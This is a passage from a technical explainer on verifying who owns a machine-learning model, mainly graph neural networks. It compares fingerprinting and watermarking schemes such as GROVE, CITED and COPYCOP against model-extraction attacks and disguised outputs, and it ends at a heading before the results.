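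Other researchers have applied the idea to language models. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner records a prompt, the model's normal answer and a different target answer, and counts a match only if the suspect gives the target answer. This prevents an accuser from exploiting agreement on correct answers, but wouldn't by itself stop them from finding prompts that lead most models to the same wrong answer. *iSeal* (2025) addresses false claims with a watermark that depends on a secret encoder, which the owner keeps outside the model. Only a model trained with that encoder can pass.

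### Checking or replacing the accuser's pictures

A verifier can expose many dishonest claims by running the accuser's pictures on independent models of its own. If those models match too, the pictures aren't evidence of theft. Liu and colleagues consider this an effective check, but warn that an accuser could file repeated claims to learn how the verifier's models behave, and then design pictures that those models don't match. They suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

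The accuser could also provide a cryptographic proof that it generated the fingerprint correctly. To be secure, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model too, but Liu and colleagues think that would take far too much computation.

Adversarial training can only partly protect an innocent developer. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is below the moderate threshold for conferrable examples but still above the one for trigger images. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. An accuser could respond by altering the pictures more strongly.

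The verifier can avoid most of these problems by generating the test inputs itself. With a fingerprint, it can wait until a dispute arises to do this, so developers only have to register their models beforehand. Waheed and colleagues say this makes their scheme for graph neural networks immune to adversarially generated fingerprints.

The accuser still supplies the target model, though, and Liu and colleagues point out that the accuser can manipulate it so that even a correctly generated fingerprint incriminates others. In dataset inference, the accuser can manipulate the training data in advance, so a neutral verifier doesn't help. It also doesn't prevent honest errors. In Waheed and colleagues' tests, the basic version of their scheme wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of independent models, depending on the dataset. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 34 of the 990 independent services in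 the example.

### A dispute from start to finish

Waheed and colleagues combine registration with a verifier that chooses the inputs. If the plant-disease firm and its rival followed their protocol, a dispute would go like this:

1. **Commitment.** Before launch, each developer computes a commitment to its finished model, such as a cryptographic hash.
2. **Timestamp.** The developer posts the hash to a blockchain, sends it to a public timestamping service, or asks the verifier to sign it with the date. The firm does this on 3 March and the rival on 10 June.
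3. **Claim.** The firm sends the verifier its hash and timestamp and names the rival. The verifier then asks the rival for its own.
4. **Order of dates.** The verifier checks that each model fits its hash and timestamp. It would reject the claim if the firm's date were not the earlier one.
5. **Inspection.** The verifier examines both models for unusual layers that could disguise the outputs. It also checks that the rival's public service gives exactly the same outputs as the registered model, in case the rival has submitted a harmless substitute.
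6. **Queries.** The verifier draws new inputs of the same kind as the firm's training data and sends them to both models.
7. **Verdict.** The verifier compares the two sets of outputs. In Waheed and colleagues' scheme, a trained network judges each pair, and the verifier declares the suspect a surrogate if more than half the pairs are similar.

The verifier sees both models in this procedure, so the rival has to cooperate, and both firms have to trust the verifier with valuable property. Waheed and colleagues mention cryptographic methods and secure hardware that could let the verifier run its checks without seeing the models, but leave the design to others. The verifier also needs suitable data and enough expertise to train models for comparison.

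The dates show only who registered first. A thief who registers a stolen model before its owner does would appear to have had it first, so owners need to register before they release anything. An honest developer who retrains its model gets a new hash with a later date, and would have to keep its old registrations to show that it had a model first.

Waheed and colleagues assume that every developer registers their model, and suggest that regulators or insurers might one day require it. Shao and colleagues note that no suitable registry exists yet and propose that patent offices or AI regulators run one. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registration timestamp. In their version of the protocol, the verifier compares dates only if the suspect has registered, so an unregistered developer cannot use dates as a defence. A dishonest accuser could then query the developer's finished model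 and design pictures that match that model and no other, and the verifier's independent models would not expose the fraud.

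## Does fingerprinting carry over to graph neural networks?

Most image fingerprints come from altering a picture a little at a time until it crosses a decision boundary. That search is awkward on a graph, so GROVE, a scheme by Waheed and colleagues, fingerprints a graph neural network (GNN) by its node embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each node. GROVE detected every extracted copy in their own tests except some that they had pruned, and about three quarters of the copies in another team's tests.

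### A GNN on four farms

Suppose the plant-disease firm also sells a service that predicts which disease a farm is most likely to get. The input is a graph in which each node is a farm and an edge joins two farms that trade seedlings. Farm A trades with B and C, and C also trades with D. Each farm's two features are the share of its leaves with orange spots and the share with white powder.

In one round of computation, the network averages each farm's features with those of its neighbours. It then multiplies the averages by trained weights and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose that the weights produce these two numbers for each farm:

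(R(2 × orange − powder), R(2 × powder − orange))

As before, R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The resulting pair is the farm's node embedding. A final layer turns it into a label, here by choosing "rust" if the first number is larger and "mildew" if the second is. The values in the table are invented.

| Farm | Own features (orange, powder) | Average with neighbours | Embedding | Label |
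|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0, 1.10 | Mildew |
| B | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0, 1.00 | Mildew |
| C | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.37 | Rust |
| D | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.40 | Rust |

Farm A has more orange spots than powder, but the network predicts mildew because A trades with two powdery farms. A second round would also bring A information from D, through C. Real embeddings are much longer (256 numbers in the GROVE experiments), and their entries rarely have such a clear meaning.

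Most GNNs follow the same pattern in each round:

new embedding of v = AGG(old embedding of v, MSG(old embeddings of v's neighbours))

MSG gathers information from the neighbours, and AGG combines it with the node's own information. GNN designs differ mainly in these two functions. GraphSAGE typically averages the neighbours' information, GIN adds it up, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

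Transductive GNNs learn to label the nodes of one fixed graph and need retraining when that graph gains a node. Inductive GNNs can process graphs they have never seen, which a paid service has to do. GROVE and the extraction attack it was designed to detect both concern inductive GNNs.

### How a thief extracts a GNN

*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021; not the CREDIT team) describes how to copy such a service using only its answers. The thief collects a graph of the same kind as the target's training data, submits it and records a response for each node. The response may be the node's embedding, its class probabilities, or only its position on a two-dimensional map that the service generates for visualisation.

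The thief then trains a new GNN to minimise

L = (1/n) Σᵥ ‖ĥᵥ − rᵥ‖

where n is the number of nodes, rᵥ is the target's response for node v, and ĥᵥ is the surrogate's output for that node. If the target returns (0, 1.10) for farm A and the surrogate produces (0.30, 0.70), the distance between them is 0.50. Training reduces the average distance and so pulls the surrogate's outputs toward the target's.

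Next, the thief freezes this GNN and trains a small separate classifier to turn its outputs into labels. The classifier learns from correct labels the thief already has rather than from the target's labels. So when the service returns embeddings, everything the thief has copied is in the surrogate's embeddings.

The thief may not know the edges, as when a social network might show users' profiles but hide their friendships. In that case the thief links nodes with similar features, refines the links by training, and submits the reconstructed graph. The table gives results for PubMed, a network of 19,717 medical papers linked by citations. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the target give the same label. The ranges cover three target architectures with accuracies of 90.5% to 92.4%.

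| Response | Accuracy, edges known | Fidelity, edges known | Accuracy, edges guessed | Fidelity, edges guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 87.5–88.1% | 90.5–94.1% | 87.5–88.1% | 90.5–94.1% |
| Probabilities | 86.9–87.5% | 89.8–92.4% | 86.7–87.8% | 89.7–92.8% |
| Map positions | 74.3–84.4% | 73.3–88.8% | 73.9–85.0% | 73.8–89.3% |

Hiding the edges does little to protect the target from a thief who can guess them well. On CiteSeer, another citation network, surrogates of a GAT model reached 87.9% accuracy with the refined edges, 73.7% with simple nearest-neighbour links and 41.1% with random ones.

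Few queries are enough to copy a graph neural network. When a GraphSAGE target returned embeddings, querying it with 3% of PubMed's nodes (about 590 papers) produced a surrogate with 83.9% accuracy. Using nine times as many nodes raised accuracy only to 87.0%. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, later achieved higher fidelity with fewer queries. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, compared twelve attacks on ten graphs and found that the strongest exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs. Most of the attacks took only minutes.

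### Why image fingerprints are hard to transfer

An image fingerprint consists of separate pictures, and altering one does not affect the model's output for another. Nodes in a graph are linked, so altering one can change the output for others. If the owner raises farm A's orange share from 0.50 to 0.80, B's embedding changes from (0, 1.00) to (0.25, 0.85), and C's also changes. Adjusting one node to fit a fingerprint may therefore stop a neighbouring node from fitting. The owner also has to store and submit each fingerprint node with its surroundings, because the model's output for the node depends on them.

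Edges cause a second difficulty because they are either present or absent. *EvA* (2025), which describes an attack on graphs, represents every edge change as flipping entries in a table of zeros and ones. IPGuard's search, however, depends on making many tiny changes and stopping once the new label leads by a chosen margin. In the farm example, removing the edge between C and D changes C's embedding from (0.67, 0.37) to (0.20, 0.80). Rust led by 0.30 before the change, and mildew leads by 0.60 afterward. The owner can't remove half an edge to get a smaller lead. Features can also be binary, as in CiteSeer, where each paper has 602 entries that each record whether a given word is present.

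Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) identified both problems in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which they present as the first study of such attacks. They also found it hard to define an unnoticeable change, because nobody can judge a large graph by eye. They therefore kept statistics such as the distribution of links per node close to those of the original graph. An owner would have a similar problem hiding fingerprint queries from a thief who filters out odd-looking graphs.

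Distance to the decision boundary is also hard to define on a graph. Dataset inference measures it for a picture by stepping away in a random direction until the label changes. On a graph, a step could alter the node's own features, a neighbour's features or an edge, and there is no obvious way to decide how large a feature change is equivalent to changing one edge. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines a boundary between adjacent classes in the usual way, but says that the GNN cannot effectively form an explicit one.

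Waheed and colleagues concluded that dataset inference, conferrable examples and universal perturbations would not transfer easily to GNNs. They also noted that the best attacks on GNNs succeeded 35% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for images. This comparison is now out of date, because *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) reports attacks that removed 87% to 98% of the accuracy of GraphAny, a model meant to work on many different graphs. Random changes of the same size usually had almost no effect.

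Attack success also depends heavily on the test, so the 35% figure was never a fixed ceiling. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments under one protocol. With a single change to the graph after training, the strongest attack fooled a standard GNN on 32% of the chosen nodes in Cora, a citation network, and on 35% in CiteSeer. Against a GNN with a built-in defence, no single-change attack exceeded 9% on either dataset. Ngo and colleagues also found that earlier studies tended to underrepresent nodes with many links, which are harder to attack.

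Adversarial examples for GNNs are therefore feasible, but a fingerprint needs examples that fool the target's surrogates without fooling independent models. The difficulties above make such examples harder to find but don't rule them out. AnaFP, which relies on decision boundaries, did well on protein graphs, and *CITED* (2026) proposes a boundary-based signature specifically for GNNs.

### Embeddings as the fingerprint

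Watermarks for GNNs already existed when Waheed and colleagues posted GROVE in 2023 (published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024). Some owners, for instance, trained their models to recognise random subgraphs. Waheed and colleagues rejected watermarking because it changes the model and because extraction had removed many watermarks from image models. Zhao and colleagues later found that extraction also weakened GNN watermarks, using a graph of computer products that customers bought together. All four watermarks they tested were perfectly readable in the target model, but their verification rates in extracted copies ranged from 0% to 59%.

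GROVE, which Waheed and colleagues present as the first fingerprint for GNNs, leaves the target unchanged. It relies on two independently trained GNNs usually arranging their embeddings differently. A rival's farm model could represent mildew by the first number and rust by the second, so that farm A's embedding would be (1.10, 0) instead of (0, 1.10). The rival's final layer would use that order and return the same label. Training a surrogate on the target's embeddings pushes it to keep the target's order, because the loss penalises any difference from the target's numbers.

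Waheed and colleagues first checked this idea by plotting embeddings from many models. They could distinguish the embeddings of two models trained on the same data, even when both had the same architecture. In 108 combinations of a target, a surrogate and an independent model, the surrogate's embeddings overlapped with the target's, while the independent model's were distinct. Embeddings seem to be evidence that a model was copied, not just trained on the same data. This distinction matters when two firms license the same data.

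### How GROVE compares two models

The verifier tests a suspect in four steps:

1. It sends the same graph to the target and the suspect and collects both embeddings of every node.
2. It subtracts the two embeddings of each node entry by entry and squares the differences.
3. It passes each list of squared differences to a small neural network, the detector, which classifies the pair of embeddings as similar or not similar.
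4. It declares the suspect a surrogate if more than half of the pairs are similar.

For farm A, the target's embedding is (0, 1.10). A surrogate that returns (0.10, 1.00) gives squared differences of (0.01, 0.01), which the detector should classify as similar. The rival that returns (1.10, 0) gives (1.21, 1.21), which it should classify as not similar.

Waheed and colleagues first tried to separate surrogates from independent models without a detector, by setting a threshold on the ordinary distance between each pair of embeddings. The distances for surrogates and independent models overlapped so much that any threshold produced many errors.

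A single distance can fail in this way because it combines all the entries and discards the pattern among them. Suppose a surrogate's squared differences are (0.81, 0.01, 0.01) and an independent model's are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The surrogate matches the target closely on two of the three entries, yet its total of 0.83 is higher than the independent model's 0.75. Any threshold on the total that flags the surrogate would also flag the independent model. A detector that has learned to give the first entry less weight could separate them.

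To train the detector, the verifier builds three independent models and two surrogates for each target. Each node in the verification graph provides one example per model. PubMed's verification graph has 1,972 nodes, so the five models provide 5,916 examples of dissimilar pairs and 3,944 of similar ones. An image scheme that treats each model as one example would get only five. But the graph examples all come from the same five models, so they can't show how other developers' models would behave.

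### GROVE's results

The experiments used six graphs with 3,025 to 34,493 nodes. Three are networks of papers linked by citations, one links papers that share an author, one links researchers who have written together, and one links products that Amazon customers bought together. The target and the independent models could each be GraphSAGE, GAT or GIN, and the surrogates used two of these architectures.

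Waheed and colleagues trained the target and all the independent models on the same 40% of each graph's nodes, to recreate the hard case where two firms train on the same archive. They trained the surrogates on a separate 40% and used the remaining nodes to measure accuracy and run the ownership test.

For each target, the evaluation used 27 new independent models and 18 new surrogates from each attack setting, and each experiment was repeated five times. The detector had been trained only on surrogates made with known edges.

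| Graph | Surrogates' fidelity, edges known | Surrogates missed | Independent models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (papers sharing an author) | 93% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon (products) | 87% | 0% | 3.4% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Coauthor (researchers) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| DBLP (citations) | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| PubMed (citations) | 92% | 0% | 0.2% |

GROVE also caught every surrogate made with guessed edges. Typically, about 90% of a surrogate's pairs were similar, compared with about 10% for an independent model, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. The falsely accused models must have resembled the target on most nodes, because if every independent model had a 10% chance of matching on each of the 765 nodes in Amazon's verification graph, practically none would match on more than half of them. Testing more nodes would therefore not have cleared the accused models.

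The independent models shared the target's training data, but they were not very varied. They had the same three architectures as the models used to train the detector, and differed from those mainly in their random starting weights. The results therefore don't show how the detector would classify a rival model with an unfamiliar architecture, which could produce embeddings unlike any in the detector's training data.

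Zhao and colleagues ran GROVE's released code on extracted copies from their own benchmark. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of independent models but detected just 74% of the surrogates. The difference in detection probably comes from the attacks. In the benchmark's standard setting, the thief sees labels or class probabilities, so nothing forces the copy's embeddings to match the target's. In the earlier example of 1,000 rival services, 10 of them copies, a test with these rates would flag about seven copies and four independent services. About 65% of the flagged services would be copies, compared with 16% for the test in that example.

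### Pruning and the repaired detector

Waheed and colleagues next tested whether altering the surrogates would prevent detection. Retraining only the final classifier does not, since the embeddings stay the same. GROVE also detected surrogates that had been fine-tuned in full, even when their predictions had moved well away from the target's. On DBLP, it still detected every copy after fidelity fell from 83% to 71%.

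GROVE also caught every copy made by extracting a second surrogate from the first. The extra extraction lowered accuracy on some graphs. On Amazon, for example, the average accuracy of surrogates made with known edges fell from 86% to 78%.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to train surrogates whose embeddings followed a bell-shaped distribution, while keeping their accuracy. The training didn't change the distribution, and GROVE detected every surrogate. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the experiment didn't test GROVE on embeddings with the intended distribution.

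Pruning defeated the basic version of GROVE on most graphs. The researchers set between 10% and 70% of the surrogate's weights to zero and assumed a thief would not accept losing more than five percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than that when they pruned over 40% of the weights, but on most graphs GROVE began to miss copies at only 20% to 30%. A thief could therefore prune the model enough to escape detection and still have a useful copy. The miss rate stayed low until 60% only on the Coauthor graph, the largest of the six.

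The remedy was to retrain the detector on examples that included surrogates with pruning ratios of up to 40%. The retrained detector missed almost no copies within that range and still caught all the ordinary and twice-extracted ones. It also wrongly flagged fewer independent models overall. That rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4% on Amazon and from 2.2% to zero on ACM, but rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on PubMed.

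Waheed and colleagues conjecture that the same kind of retraining could make GROVE robust against future evasion techniques. The pruning experiments show only that the detector can learn to recognise an alteration after the verifier has given it examples, and a verifier can't prepare examples of an alteration that nobody has published. Pruning, a common way of making models smaller, defeated the detector until it was retrained.

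### What the test costs

For the repaired version, the verifier trains six independent models and two surrogates, then prunes the surrogates by several amounts. This work and training the detector took between 48 minutes and just under three hours per target, with the models trained one after another on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

Those times are short because the models are small. The preparation took 8 to 12 times as long as training the target, so a GNN that needed a week of training could require two to three months of the same computing. Training the models in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. Waheed and colleagues consider this amount of computing reasonable because the verifier does the preparation only when a dispute arises, and most models will never be in one.

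### What GROVE depends on

GROVE needs embeddings from both models, but many services return only labels or probabilities. Waheed and colleagues say that the verifier could still run the test in that case with white-box access to the target. Even with embeddings, the test could miss a surrogate trained only on the target's labels. The farm surrogate, for example, could represent mildew by the first number in its embeddings and rust by the second, as an honest rival might, and so look independent.

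GROVE also relies on thieves wanting a close imitation. Shen, He and colleagues designed their attack for high fidelity as well as accuracy, and GROVE detects the resulting similarity. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a low-fidelity copy, but note that no low-fidelity attack on GNNs had been published. However, a thief who only wants to sell good disease forecasts doesn't need to reproduce the target's mistakes, and could train first on the target's answers and then increasingly on correct labels.

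Even a faithful copy of a model can produce embeddings that look different from the original's. *COPYCOP* (Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, 2026), which proposes a fingerprint meant to withstand disguised embeddings, points out that GROVE can't compare embeddings of different lengths. GROVE subtracts one embedding from the other entry by entry, which fails if the target returns 256 numbers and the suspect returns 300.

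They also tested GROVE on surrogates whose embeddings they had transformed without changing the number of entries. They paired each surrogate with independent models, compared the scores, and counted how often the transformation changed which model in a pair looked more like a copy. Rotating the embeddings, which mixes their entries but preserves the distances between nodes, changed up to 16% of these comparisons, depending on the architecture. Rotating them and multiplying them by five changed up to 48%. For two of the five architectures, neither transformation changed any comparisons.

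In the dispute protocol, the verifier inspects the suspect model for unusual layers that could transform its outputs. This would expose a thief who adds a rescaling layer to a finished surrogate. But as Nandakumar and Chakrabarti note, the thief can transform the target's embeddings first and train the surrogate to produce the transformed versions directly. The inspection would then find no extra layer.

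## Do graph fingerprints survive limited access and disguised outputs?

A thief who uses a stolen model to sell disease forecasts to farmers can return only a label, perhaps with a probability, because the customers don't need node embeddings. A thief who does return embeddings can rotate or rescale them first. Both tactics cause trouble for GROVE, which compares two models' embeddings entry by entry. Most later schemes for graph neural networks deal with only one of these tactics.

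### Working from class probabilities

*Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GROVE using class probabilities instead of embeddings. The first test was easy because the detector had trained on surrogates with the same architectures and number of layers as the thief's, built from the same query nodes. GROVE identified every copy on Cora, 22% on CiteSeer and none on Amazon, DBLP or PubMed. Where it failed, it classified almost every suspect as independent, so it flagged no independent models. In the hardest test, where the suspects had an extra layer and architectures the detector had not been trained on, it also wrongly flagged 20% to 40% of the independent models on Amazon.

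This is probably because GROVE relies on independent networks arranging their embeddings differently, whereas accurate networks produce similar class probabilities. Any competent service that lists rust first and mildew second will return something like (0.2, 0.8) for farm A, whether or not its developer stole the model.

Zhou and colleagues therefore judge a model on all its answers together, since differences that mean little for one node may form a pattern across a whole graph. They also have the owner plant extra evidence in the target:

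1. Before training the target, the owner picks some features at random and flips them for every node in the training data. The labels stay the same.
2. The owner trains independent models without the flips and extracts practice surrogates from the finished target.
3. For each model, the owner joins the probabilities for all the training nodes into one long list. A classifier learns to distinguish the surrogates' lists from the independent models' lists, and then judges the suspect's.

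With four farms and two diseases, each model becomes a list of eight probabilities.

Suppose one feature records whether a paper contains the word "neuron". After the flip, papers that contain the word appear to lack it in the target's training data, so the target's probabilities for real papers with that word should be slightly off. A surrogate trained on those probabilities inherits the error, but a rival model trained on the same archive does not, because its training data never had that feature flipped.

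The scheme reached high or perfect accuracy in all 16 settings, across five graphs and five architectures. It also withstood fine-tuning, pruning and a second extraction. Without the flips, its accuracy could fall below 80% in the hardest setting. The flips lower the target's own accuracy by up to 5%. For a service that is right 90% of the time, losing five points would raise the error rate from 10% to 15%. Zhou and colleagues call this an enriched fingerprint, but strictly speaking the flips are a watermark, and an owner can't add them to a finished model without retraining it. They also assume that the accuser is honest, on the grounds that developers register their models, but Liu and colleagues made false claims against image classifiers that worked despite registration.

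*GNNFingers* (2024) does not modify the target model. The owner constructs graphs, submits them to the suspect, and passes the answers to a trained verification module. The method works on models that classify nodes or whole graphs, match graphs, or predict missing links. It correctly sorted all 200 suspects in the tests on node and graph classification. If half of those were independent models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The copies in these tests were surrogates that a thief had modified after the theft. GNNFingers seems to need many known models, since it did poorly in the LiteGuard experiments, where the owner trained only one.

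*Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scheme, Canary, which also works from class probabilities. Canary searches for small graphs on which a practice surrogate and a practice independent model give the most different class scores. This resembles the search for conferrable examples in images, and it doesn't alter the target model. The verifier doesn't need to know how the thief stole the model.

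Canary detected ten kinds of theft on six datasets and withstood seven kinds of evasion. Its F1-score for the negative class, presumably the independent models, was 35.68% higher than GROVE's. F1 combines the share of "independent" verdicts that are correct with the share of independent models that the test clears. If half the suspects are independent, a test that clears every suspect scores 0.67, so the improvement is hard to interpret without the separate rates of missed copies and false accusations.

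### Watermarks and the thief's queries

Checking a GNN watermark often requires only the labels a model outputs, so limited access is less of a problem. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2021) adapted the backdoor watermark to networks that classify nodes or whole graphs. For nodes, the owner sets some features of a few training nodes to a fixed value and gives those nodes a chosen label. A suspect model that gives the same label to other nodes with that pattern is probably a copy.

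Zhou and colleagues repeated the node experiment on Cora and CiteSeer with three architectures. They marked 15% of the training nodes by changing 35 features in each. When the thief queried the target with the marked graph, the extracted copies gave the chosen label on 95% to 99% of the marked test nodes. When the thief used the original graph, they did so on only 4% to 10%, below the thresholds of about 50%. The owner therefore has to publish the marked graph and hope that the thief uses it.

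This failure matches the results for image classifiers, where a mark on unusual inputs seldom transfers to a copy trained on ordinary ones. More queries may not help. Zhao and colleagues tested nine combinations of query budget and output type on RomanEmpire, a graph in which most links join nodes with different labels, and found that extracted copies kept between 0% and 5.9% of a backdoor mark.

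Newer watermarks try to avoid backdoors. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* points out that a backdoor depends on manipulated training data, which can leave ownership ambiguous when a model simply misclassifies an input. It instead puts the mark in the explanations of a model's predictions. In *WGLE*, Li and Liu (2025) propose a mark that carries several bits, so an owner could give each customer's copy its own code. They also criticise fingerprints for requiring a lot of computation and being liable to confuse one owner's model with another's after pruning or fine-tuning.

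### Labels from nodes near the boundary

*CITED* describes a test that can use either labels or embeddings and does not change the target. The owner selects nodes from the target's own graph without altering their features or edges, which avoids the risk of changing the outputs for neighbouring nodes.

The owner first looks for nodes near the decision boundary, using a score that the paper prints as

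s(v) = R(Z₂ − Z₁) − λH

Z₁ is the highest class score for node v, Z₂ is the second highest, and R turns negative numbers into zero. H is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many classes, and λ sets the weight of H. The nodes with the lowest scores count as boundary nodes.

The first term should measure the gap between the two leading classes, but it subtracts the larger score from the smaller one. The result is never positive, so R always returns zero and only the entropy remains. With more than two classes, this can select the wrong nodes:

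| Class probabilities | Gap between top two scores | Entropy | Printed score (λ = 1) | Score with the subtraction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.04 | −1.04 | −0.35 |

The first node lies exactly on a boundary, but the printed formula ranks the second node ahead of it. Reversing the subtraction would correct the order. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, in which case it would not affect the experiments.

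The owner then adds other nodes that resemble these boundary nodes. A node is more likely to be added if its embedding and probabilities are close to those of a boundary node with the same label, and if many of its neighbours have a different label. Of two farms that the network labels "mildew", Farm A is the stronger candidate on the second criterion because one of its two trading partners is a rust farm, while Farm B's only partner is another mildew farm.

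The verifier can test a suspect by its labels, using the match rate on the selected nodes. It can also compare embeddings by treating each model's embeddings as a cloud of points and calculating the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move, at minimum, to form the other. A short distance suggests a copy.

The main AUC comparison used GCNII, a recent architecture, with 15 surrogates and 15 independent models. The watermark column gives the best AUC among three schemes on each graph.

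| Graph | CITED, embeddings | GROVE, embeddings | CITED, labels | Best watermark, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| CiteSeer | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| PubMed | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Photo (products) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Computers (products) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CS (researchers) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Physics (researchers) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

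The accompanying text also describes GROVE's separation as ideal, but these figures contradict that. With embeddings, CITED had perfect AUCs but an ARUC of only 0.59 to 0.65, so many possible thresholds would still have produced errors. An owner therefore needs known models to set the threshold, even though CITED selects its nodes without them.

The results where the verifier saw only labels are more useful to an owner with limited access, but the test favoured the owner in two ways. The thief trained on the target's full class scores, which carry more of the target's behaviour into the copy than labels do, and took the queries from the target's own graph. A thief who saw only labels and used a different graph might produce a copy that matches the target less closely. The experiments also left out GNNFingers and the scheme by Zhou and colleagues, which need probabilities but would have been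 stronger competitors than the watermarks.

*CITED* also offers theoretical guarantees, but only for a surrogate modeled as the target with small random changes to its weights. That could describe a lightly fine-tuned copy, but an extracted copy has new weights and may have a different architecture. Another problem is that the bound for embeddings becomes stronger as the distance it refers to shrinks, which would imply that a changed model often returns exactly the same embeddings as the original.

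### Inputs that leave the embedding unchanged

Labels help the verifier because a thief can't disguise them without giving customers wrong predictions. Embeddings have no fixed meaning, so a thief can swap their entries or multiply them all by five, and a customer who trains a classifier on them will hardly notice. Either change would alter the Wasserstein distance, so CITED's perfect results with embeddings apply only if the thief leaves them unchanged.

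In COPYCOP, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti use a property that survives such changes. They look for a stationary point, an input at which a small change to one node's features leaves that node's embedding almost the same. If the target's embedding stays the same, so does any function of it.

Take a model with one input number x and one output h(x). A thief applies a disguise φ, so that the copy returns φ(h(x)). By the chain rule, the slope of the copy's output is

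φ′(h(x)) × h′(x)

This product is zero wherever h′(x) is zero, whatever the disguise. If φ′ is never zero, the copy's only stationary points are those of h.

Rotation needs an output with at least two entries. Suppose the target returns (1 + (x − 3)², 4 − (x − 3)²), which has a stationary point at x = 3. The disguised copy rotates this output by 90 degrees and multiplies it by five. An independent model returns (1 + (x − 4)², 4 − (x − 4)²), which has a stationary point at x = 4. The verifier shifts x by 0.1, first from the target's stationary point and then from an ordinary point, and measures how much the output changes relative to its length.

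| Model | Output as x goes from 3 to 3.1 | Change | Output as x goes from 5 to 5.1 | Change | Ratio of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 4) → (1.01, 3.99) | 0.3% | (5, 0) → (5.41, −0.41) | 11.6% | 0.03 |
| Disguised copy | (−20, 5) → (−19.95, 5.05) | 0.3% | (0, 25) → (2.05, 27.05) | 11.6% | 0.03 |
| Independent model | (2, 3) → (1.81, 3.19) | 7.5% | (2, 3) → (2.21, 2.79) | 8.2% | 0.90 |

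The copy's outputs look nothing like the target's, but the ratio between the length of the change and the length of the output is the same, because a rotation preserves both lengths and a rescaling multiplies them by the same factor.

COPYCOP's score β is this ratio, averaged over many points:

q = ‖embedding after the nudge − embedding before‖ / ‖embedding before‖

β = (average q at the target's stationary points) / (average q at random points)

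A suspect with a β below the threshold counts as a copy. In the experiments, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti used a variant that avoids dividing by very small numbers. It ranks each q from a stationary point among the q values from random points, then averages the percentiles. Independent models should average about 50, and most did.

To find a stationary point, the verifier starts with a real graph, a node and a direction in which to nudge the node's features. It then adjusts the features in the graph until the nudge hardly affects the node's embedding, with a penalty for straying far from the original features. The edges stay fixed, so the search doesn't have to handle fractional edges. The search needs only the target's outputs, not its weights. If features must be whole numbers, the verifier nudges one of them by 1.

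About 20 to 40 stationary points were enough for nearly the best results. The test also needs an equal number of random points for comparison, and it queries each point before and after nudging it, for a total of 80 to 160 queries.

### What COPYCOP assumes

The proof first assumes that the embedding changes smoothly with the input and never shrinks to zero. Networks that use R have kinks, so they aren't smooth everywhere, but the assumption only has to hold near the queries.

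The disguise must also roughly preserve distances. If it stretches some small differences by a factor C and others by only c, the bound on the copy's β grows with (C/c)², so the bound is nine times looser if C is three times c. Exponentiation is an extreme case, because it amplifies a small change to an entry of 5 about 55 times as much as the same change to an entry of 1.

Third, COPYCOP assumes that the surrogate imitates the target with an error much smaller than the nudge. Like GROVE, it could therefore miss a low-fidelity copy.

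Finally, the proof assumes that independent models don't share all the target's stationary points. If an independent model lacks at least a fraction γ of them, it passes as an exact copy on T points with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵀ. For 20 points, this bound is about one in a million if γ = 0.5, but 36% if γ = 0.05. Nobody knows γ for models that other people will train, so the guarantee, like CREDIT's certificate for image models, depends on an assumption that only experiments can support.

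A thief might also interfere with the queries. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that the graphs look realistic and that the thief doesn't know which node or direction matters. But the suspect receives pairs of graphs that differ in only one node's features, and a filter could look for such pairs. They also argue that adding noise to the embeddings would make them less useful to customers, but the noise may not have to be large. If the nudge changes a typical embedding by 1%, noise of 1% in each answer would raise a perfect copy's β from near zero to about 0.8. The verifier could respond by using larger nudges or averaging repeated queries.

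### Results on 14 collections of graphs

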